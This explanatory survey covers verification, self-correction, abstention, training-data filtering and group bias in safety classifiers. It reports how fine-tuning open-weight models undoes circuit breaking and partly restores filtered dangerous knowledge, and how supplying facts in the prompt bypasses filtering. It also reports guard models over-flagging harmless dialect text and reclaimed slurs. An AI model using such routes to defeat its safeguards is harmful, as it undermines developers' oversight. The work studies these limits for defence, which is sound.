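In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and verifiers. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the running example, this gain is 51 percentage points. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

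Gains also depended on the kind of problem. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and on puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Gains were smaller on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Web research can be an exception if the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 reached 42% on BrowseComp, a difficult search benchmark, when a verifier chose among eight candidate answers. The best case is a program that checks formal proofs. It accepts no wrong proofs, so f is zero and the model can keep trying without lowering the accuracy of what passes.

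Adding more language models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In the data Iyengar studied, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the system's final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, and accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

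Requiring every verifier to accept an answer has a similar problem. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers a case where half the answers are right, each verifier catches 70% of the wrong ones, and the error correlation is 0.3. Five verifiers give an accuracy of 95.3%, compared with 99.8% if their errors were independent. As in a cascade of harm filters, the later stages get only the harder cases. Some wrong answers may get past every verifier of a given kind. If 4 of the 80 wrong answers in the running example did, accuracy could not rise above 83%, no matter how many verifiers of that kind the developer added.

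More evidence from the same source can fail to correct an error. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines programming tasks that contain a false premise, in which a model writes tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced how often the system chose a wrong program when a right one was available, because the tests shared the verifier's mistake. Extra checking can still help if it uses the evidence better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better choices among candidates when the verifier gives finer-grained scores, repeats its evaluation and judges separate criteria.

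Adding a review by a different model also seems to help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the improvement may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from its being different.

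### Asking a model to correct itself

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

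Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this method, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K. Without the correct answers, the models could not reliably identify their own mistakes, and being asked to look for problems may have led them to change right answers. With nine answers per problem, debate between copies of a model reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote.

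Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects of revision. If a is the initial accuracy, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate.

An accurate model has many more right answers to spoil than mistakes to fix. At GPT-4's initial accuracy of 95.5%, a revision that fixed half of the wrong answers would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 2.4% of the right ones.

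Zhang tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17% to 43%, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 right answers wrong. Zhang set tight length limits in some runs, so revision may sometimes have helped by giving the model more room to finish its answer.

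Training models to correct themselves was difficult at first. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) summarises two problems that Kumar and colleagues identified in 2024 with training on examples of corrections. Models learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not their own, or they gave a strong first answer and then hardly revised it. Kumar and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own answers and is rewarded for correct results.

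Newer reasoning models check their work while writing the first answer. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check then added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Models may have some ability to correct themselves before they receive reasoning training. Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning and found that even models without this training could notice and repair them (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, 2025).

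However, better reasoning doesn't supply missing facts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can also abstain instead of trying again. If the model in the running example makes one attempt at each of 100 equally hard questions, the verifier passes 28 answers, 71% of them correct. Two independent verifiers pass about 21, 96% of them correct. Adding the second verifier raises accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. The user still receives all 20 correct answers here, but only because these verifiers never reject a correct answer.

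A model's expressions of doubt are a poor guide to which answers to withhold. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), withholding every answer that expressed doubt would have removed only 24.7% of the wrong answers, along with 11.1% of the right ones.

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so withholding the whole answer discards the true ones too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims. Their method splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score, such as how often the model repeats the claim when asked again. It then has to set a threshold and delete the claims that score below it.

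To find the threshold, people check the claims in a set of sample answers. For each sample answer, the method calculates the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims, a rule that *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates formally. With 99 sample answers and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 90th smallest. If a new question comes from the same source as the samples, the threshold its answer requires is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chosen threshold therefore has at least a 90% chance of removing every false claim from the new answer.

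The guarantee covers whole answers, so one false claim counts as a failure. It is also an average over all questions, so the method can fail more often on some topics if it fails less often on others. It doesn't hold if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the samples.

The method also deletes true claims. Suppose an answer contains five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the one scored 0.6 is false. Any threshold that removes it also removes the two true claims below it. If the samples led to a threshold of 0.85, only one of the four true claims would remain. An empty answer would meet the guarantee, so developers also need to measure how much useful content remains. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80–90% on factual questions and maths problems while keeping most of the original output. In a mathematical argument, deleting one doubtful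 step can leave later steps unsupported.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers who want high benchmark scores have little reason to add a layer that abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, even an unlikely guess scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because developers optimise them for such tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MATH and the software benchmark SWE-bench among the major tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

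The table scores the single-attempt example under this rule and under one that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| System | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 | −60 |
| Verifier that accepts all right answers | 20 | 8 | 72 | 20 | 12 |
| Verifier that accepts 90% of right answers | 18 | 8 | 74 | 18 | 10 |

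Without a penalty for wrong answers, the first verifier prevents 72 of them but does not raise the score, and the second, more realistic verifier lowers it. With a one-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate the rankings to change their scoring, because adding a separate hallucination test would still reward guessing on all the others.

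## What does filtering the training data change?

Most of the layers described so far are added around a finished model. A training-data filter removes documents before the model can learn from them. If the model never learns how to make a weapon, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge, and someone who downloads the model can't restore it by switching off a safeguard. But the filter's mistakes also become part of the model, where they are hard to find and slow to correct.

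Developers rarely publish the details of these filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, mentions automated filtering of sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues give a much fuller account in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They built a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used research papers on topics such as virus engineering as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

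### From word lists to classifiers

The first stage of the filter is a word list. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target topics. The final list has 6,178 terms that are much more typical of these papers than of ordinary biology. This stage flags any document that contains two or more of them. Looking up words takes very little computing, so it could screen all 410 million documents in the main training set. It flagged 8.4% of them.

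The second stage is a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It checks the text of each flagged document and returns the harmless ones to the training set. The two stages form a cascade, so the classifier can't catch a dangerous document that the word list missed. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The word list needs high recall for this to work. On one test set, it caught 98% of the target documents with a precision of 44%, but over a third of the documents in that set were on the target topics. Precision would be as high in the main training set only if almost 4% of its documents were on those topics, which seems unlikely for general web text.

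People can't review every flagged document. The word list flagged about 34.5 million, and checking them at one minute each would take about 575,000 hours. People usually apply their judgement earlier, by labelling examples to train the classifier. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes this process for a filter that removed violent and sexual images from an image generator's training data. OpenAI began with a few hundred examples of each kind. Its staff then labelled images the classifier had flagged, to find false positives, and images similar to those it had missed.

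### Mistakes without a notice

When a request filter wrongly blocks the pharmacology student from the first section, she sees a refusal and can complain. The developer can find the block in its records and change the threshold the next day. If a data filter had removed the documents about captopril, she would get a vague or wrong answer with no notice, as with Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5. Even the developer could not easily tell whether the filter was responsible or the model was bad at pharmacology. Restoring the missing knowledge would take more training.

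Some of the mistakes made by the filter in *Deep Ignorance* are easy to recognise. It removed an article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. O'Brien and colleagues think its false-positive rate is probably high, but they did not measure it on the real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

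A single mistake of this kind does little harm, since the web has plenty of other articles about basketball. In a request filter, by contrast, every false flag affects a user. Random false positives in a data filter mostly just remove some training text. Systematic ones are worse, because if the filter removes most of the writing on a subject, the model has little text left to learn from.

Even the loss of ordinary text may matter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained with enough computing power learn useful things from supposedly poor text and do best without a quality filter. The paper studies filtering for quality rather than safety, but it suggests that harmless documents are worth keeping even when they look worthless.

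Developers often accept many false positives. OpenAI set its image filter to catch nearly all unwanted images, reasoning that it would be much easier to teach the model more later than to make it forget something.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Training had a long main phase and a short final phase with more scientific material. The "strong" filter used only the word list in both phases. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Another version used both the word list and the classifier throughout training.

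The table shows each model's accuracy on questions about the target biology and its average score on four general tests. Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions.

| Filter | Target biology, multiple choice | Target biology, each answer scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added in final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
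| Classifier added in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models may have learned even less than their multiple-choice scores suggest. On the original version of this test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. When the models scored each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing.

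Adding the classifier returned many documents to the training set while barely changing what the model knew about the target biology. The second stage therefore looks worthwhile, although the higher general scores are weak evidence for it because most of the improvement came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, so there was less knowledge to remove than in a stronger model. Llama 3.1 8B, which is of similar size, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions.

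### Retraining the model or handing it the facts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and fine-tune it by training it further on new material. Fine-tuning usually defeats safeguards the developer added after the main training, often within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the target material.

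O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had nothing to do with weapons, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

Ten thousand steps is still not much work, and each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used in their attacks is part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

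Filtering did not stop models from answering when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. With the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand a scientific text. Models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even with the summary in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking are useful together because they fail against different attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

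Someone who can find the right paper may not need the model to read it. The weakness matters more if the model can search for many papers and combine them. The weakness could even be an advantage in a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer could connect the model to a restricted library only for vetted scientists.

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of them. A model can learn to be rude, or to comply with a bad request, from almost any text, whereas the precise facts it needs to explain a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents.

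### Hiding words instead of documents

A document about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence about dangerous bacteria. A filter that works on whole documents has to either discard the rest of the text or keep that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried hiding only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology.

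One measure of the effect is how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computing to match document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match token filtering. Both methods had more effect on larger models. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other subjects.

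When Rathi and Radford randomly swapped some labels, even a small increase in label errors made the filter much less effective, presumably because the model could learn from the medical text the filter missed. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text of every kind, but it also makes the model worse at other subjects.

The type of filter also affected how well a later layer, refusal training, worked. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who compared the two filters only by what the models knew would miss this difference.

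Rathi and Radford found that a developer could train a model on the filtered-out material later, fairly efficiently and without starting again, and so offer a fuller version to trusted users. They caution that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that a filter misses.

### A hacking filter on a current model

The Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data for a far larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found material about cyberattacks in its mid-training data (text used late in training) and in its practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both and kept material about general programming.

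The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the filter removed only part of the improvement over it.

One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can understand a large program and find its bugs can work out many attacks without having studied any. Facts about a particular virus are harder to work out from general biology. Moonshot may also have left some cyberattack material in the earlier training data. The scores don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

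### Who disappears from the data

Systematic errors in a filter can remove some groups' writing from the training data, as happened with an older filter used on C4, a large collection of web text. C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of mostly sexual words, whatever the context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), an audit of data filters and guard models, recounts what Dodge and colleagues found when they examined C4 in 2021. Such lists removed non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of identity terms and body parts. The C4 filter had no second stage that could restore these pages.

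OpenAI found a similar problem in 2022 with its filter for DALL·E 2. The filter removed about 5% of the training images, most of which did not break OpenAI's content policy. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. Given the prompt "a ceo", an earlier image model trained on the unfiltered data tended to show men, and the version trained on filtered data showed men almost exclusively.

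OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifier might be biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentioned both possibilities again.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filter had removed most often. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining photos then show cats, and counting each dog photo twice restores the even split.

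Real images fall into too many categories to balance by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, using equal samples of each. It then gave each remaining image the weight

P(full | image) / P(filtered | image).

In the example, dogs make up 50% of the full dataset and 33% of the filtered one. A dog photo therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the full dataset and gets a weight of 1.5. A cat photo has a 43% chance and gets a weight of 0.75, so each dog again counts twice as much as each cat.

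Reweighting the images corrects the imbalance only if the classifier is fairly crude. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every image the filter keeps the same weight, leaving the imbalance in place. OpenAI used a simple classifier that recognised broad categories.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and the model's images were much closer to those of the unfiltered model. Reweighting makes the remaining images of women count for more, but it can't restore the variety of those the filter removed. It is also meant only to reproduce the original dataset, including its shortage of female chief executives.

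## Which people and topics do filters misjudge?

The word list used to filter C4 removed harmless writing by queer people because the writing contained listed words, and anyone could see this by reading the list. A trained classifier can make the same kind of mistake, but it has no list to inspect. If its training examples link a group's way of writing with abuse, it will flag that group's harmless messages more often than other people's.

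### How a classifier learns a group disparity

The disparity can begin with the people who label the training data. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled for toxicity. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, that likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" (r = 0.42).

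Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on this collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3%) than on the white-aligned ones (87.5%). Accuracy could be that high despite the wrong flags only if the workers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive, which left few tweets to flag wrongly. A developer who compared only accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for Black writers.

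Some of the labels were probably wrong too. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers identified the dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider each author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

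Abusive messages often name their targets, so a classifier may also learn to treat a word for a group of people, such as "Muslim", as a sign of abuse. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gave the open classifier toxic-bert two versions of a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The version with a Christian man scored 0.68 and the version with a Muslim man scored 0.90, so a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second.

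Ghimire also found that 10,000 tweets in African American English had an average toxicity score nearly twice as high as 10,000 tweets in standard American English. This evidence is weaker because the two sets differed in content as well as dialect, and Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used a language model to translate 4,616 image-generation prompts into five English dialects while keeping the content the same, then tested the filters that screen such prompts. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a dialect associated with Mexican Americans. A description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in the standard version and 0.69 in African American English.

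Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount did not explain these gaps. Kim and colleagues blame training data that is mostly standard English, and report that retraining the filter on a balanced mix of dialects removes the gap.

The direction of the error depended on the filter and the dialect. The same filter flagged only 8% of harmless prompts in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service hardly ever flagged harmless prompts in standard English, but it caught 30% of the toxic ones. In African American and Jamaican English, it caught 3 to 5 percentage points fewer. Making every filter more lenient towards dialect would therefore reduce one filter's false alarms but cause another to miss more toxic prompts.

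Other layers can add to the disparity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that data filters disproportionately remove African American English, and that the dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on texts in this dialect.

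### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs against them as terms of pride or friendship. The same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider, and a filter that receives only the text cannot reliably identify who wrote it.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to that community. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation systems did not consistently outperform the general-purpose models.

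The written policies differ more than these results suggest. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, so a friendly use of a reclaimed slur should pass. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs, and it is unclear whether that includes reclaimed ones. WildGuard reports only whether a request is harmful, so an outsider can't tell which rule led to a flag. It was also designed for chatbot conversations, so social media posts are a harder test for it.

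Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions could affect only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and they changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions.

### What data filters and guard models flag

Stranisci and colleagues ran four data filters and three guard models on the same sentences from the web. Two of the filters are trained classifiers and two are word lists. One list contains slurs, and the other, which was used for C4, contains mostly sexual words.

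Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two systems. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The guard models agreed only weakly with three of the data filters, but more with the sexual word list, at 0.25 to 0.50. The higher agreement doesn't prove that the guards react to single words, since sexual text usually contains sexual words.

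Some of the disagreement arises because the filters have different policies. All four data filters passed 257,210 of the sentences, and each guard model then flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of those. About 69% of Llama Guard 3's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the data filters was built to detect. About 75% of MD-Judge's flags were for toxicity and the way a text represents groups of people. Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics.

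The next table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention different groups.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high because the table covers only sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. Some of those sentences may have deserved a flag, so the rates are not false-positive rates. In the largest gap, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans also contained a word from the sexual list, so the guard may have flagged them for sexual content rather than for the region.

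Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged, including a film review that mentions an African-American drag queen. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are probably too high for ordinary web text.

Guard models can also miss whole kinds of bias. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested Llama Guard 3 on texts from twelve datasets. It missed 44% of the biased texts and flagged 18% of the unbiased ones. Even with ten worked examples in its prompt, it caught none of the biased texts in two datasets about gender and occupations, although it did well on hate speech. A sentence that assumes a nurse must be a woman isn't hateful, so the guard's purpose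 probably explains these misses as much as its accuracy does.

Small classifiers trained for the task did much better, and one missed only about 5% of biased texts. But another had a miss rate up to 44 percentage points higher on texts aimed at both gender and sexual orientation than on texts aimed at only one of them.

### Which groups get less protection

Models' own refusals also vary by group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why the group should not hold important jobs. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. An ideal model would refuse every prompt, so a lower refusal rate for one group means that the model protects that group less.

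The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim. They refused less often for Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women, heterosexuals and Taoists, though GPT-4o's differences by gender were not statistically significant. When a request combined a group that drew frequent refusals with one that drew fewer, the models tended to refuse it about as often as requests about the first group alone.

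Newer classifiers also give women less protection. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models from Chinese developers on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detectors. Each template appears in seven versions that differ only in the group they name, and 325 of the templates are hateful. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full test set.

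Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other six groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women.

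Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, and the change was not statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now let through statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list.

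Women can therefore face both kinds of error. The guard models that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged sentences that mention women more often than those that mention men, while these classifiers missed more of the attacks on women. Making a filter less sensitive to the word "women" might reduce the extra flagging but would probably make the filter miss even more attacks.

### When the test set creates the gap

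Wang and Song found that gaps between groups were much less stable for false positives than for misses. On the full test set, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only the templates that all seven groups share, the model's excess false-positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8.

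Most of the original gap came from differences in the examples the test used for each group. Eight of GLM's 13 false flags on statements about Black people were for reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. A group with more of these difficult examples will have a higher false-positive rate even if the classifier treats every identity word the same way.

A developer who saw only the 10.4% figure might raise the threshold for all messages about Black people to equalise the false-positive rates. That would let through more real abuse of Black people, and it might not help with reclaimed slurs, which could still score above the new threshold. Training on examples of reclaimed language would address the cause more directly. The gap in misses for women, by contrast, remains when the wording is identical, so rebalancing the test set would not remove it.

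The larger false-positive gap can still matter to users, because people who use reclaimed slurs will have more harmless messages blocked. The controlled comparison helps identify the cause of the gap, but a developer needs to measure the gap on the product's own traffic to know how many people it affects.

### Stacking filters with different policies

Suppose filter A often misjudges dialect and misses more abuse of women, while filter B, trained on a different policy, often misjudges text about transgender people and misses more abuse of immigrants. The rates in the table are invented, and the filters' errors are assumed to be independent.

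| Error | Filter A | Filter B | Block if either flags | Block if both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged: most | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Harmless messages flagged: in dialect | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Harmless messages flagged: about transgender people | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Abuse missed: of most groups | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Abuse missed: of women | 20% | 10% | 2% | 28% |
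| Abuse missed: of immigrants | 10% | 20% | 2% | 28% |

If a system blocks whatever either filter flags, it blocks the harmless messages that each filter wrongly flags, so two groups now have more harmless messages blocked than other people do. Blocking only what both filters flag lets through any harmful message that either one misses, so two groups get less protection. If each filter independently flagged 3% of harmless messages in dialect, blocking whatever either flags would block 5.9% of them, compared with 2% of most other harmless messages.

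The studies described here measure parts of this process, but none measures all of it in one system. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that false refusals accumulated in a stack, but they did not break them down by group. Stranisci and colleagues found that guards with different policies flag different topics but are still biased against some of the same groups. They did not report how often at least one guard flagged each group, or train a model on filtered data and then add a guard. The claim that stacking these layers would widen the gaps between groups in a finished product is therefore an inference.

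Wang and Song found that all four of their classifiers were wrong on 26 HateCheck statements, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these cases, the classifiers flagged abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't count as protected groups. Requiring all four to agree would leave those flags in place, because all four count more kinds of abuse as hate speech than HateCheck does.

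### What a guard does to biased conversations

A chatbot can also express bias in its own answers, sometimes only after several turns. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who asks polite questions related to a stereotype and adapts each question to the chatbot's last answer. By the fifth turn, 9% to 26% of conversations contained a biased answer, depending on the chatbot and the instructions given to the simulated user. Another 8% to 11% had their first biased answer between the sixth and tenth turns.

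Hida and colleagues then applied the guard model ShieldGemma to the finished conversations. If ShieldGemma scored a question or an answer at 0.5 or higher, they counted that turn and every later one as blocked. They did the same with conversations from an older benchmark, in which the user follows a fixed, often hostile script.

The guard had blocked most of the scripted conversations by the fifth turn. It blocked fewer of the adaptive ones, and some of those it let through contained biased answers. The guard therefore reduced visible bias in the scripted conversations largely by ending them, which also prevented any unbiased answers that would have followed.

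The user's wording probably caused many of these blocks. In one scripted category, where the user keeps objecting to the chatbot's answers, the user's messages scored 0.65 on average, while the chatbots' answers averaged 0.06 to 0.22. In the adaptive conversations, the user's messages averaged only 0.13 to 0.15, so a polite user could receive a biased answer without triggering the guard.

The measure of bias is uncertain. A language model judged the answers, and it counted any answer that made a stereotype seem reasonable as biased. In one conversation, the user asked whether it was a valid concern that children are more trouble than they're worth, and the judge marked the chatbot's agreement as biased. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 79% of a sample of 125 answers.

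## Can adjusting outputs equalise errors between groups?

A developer may be unable to retrain a filter that misclassifies one group more often than another, for instance because another company owns the model or retraining costs too much. The developer can still change how the system uses the filter's scores, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro developed the best-known method of this kind in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

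### Matching both error rates

The method is meant to produce equalised odds, which means that every group has the same recall and the same false-positive rate. A perfect classifier always meets this condition, but it can fail to meet an older one, demographic parity, which requires the system to flag the same share of every group even if one group has more items that deserve a flag.

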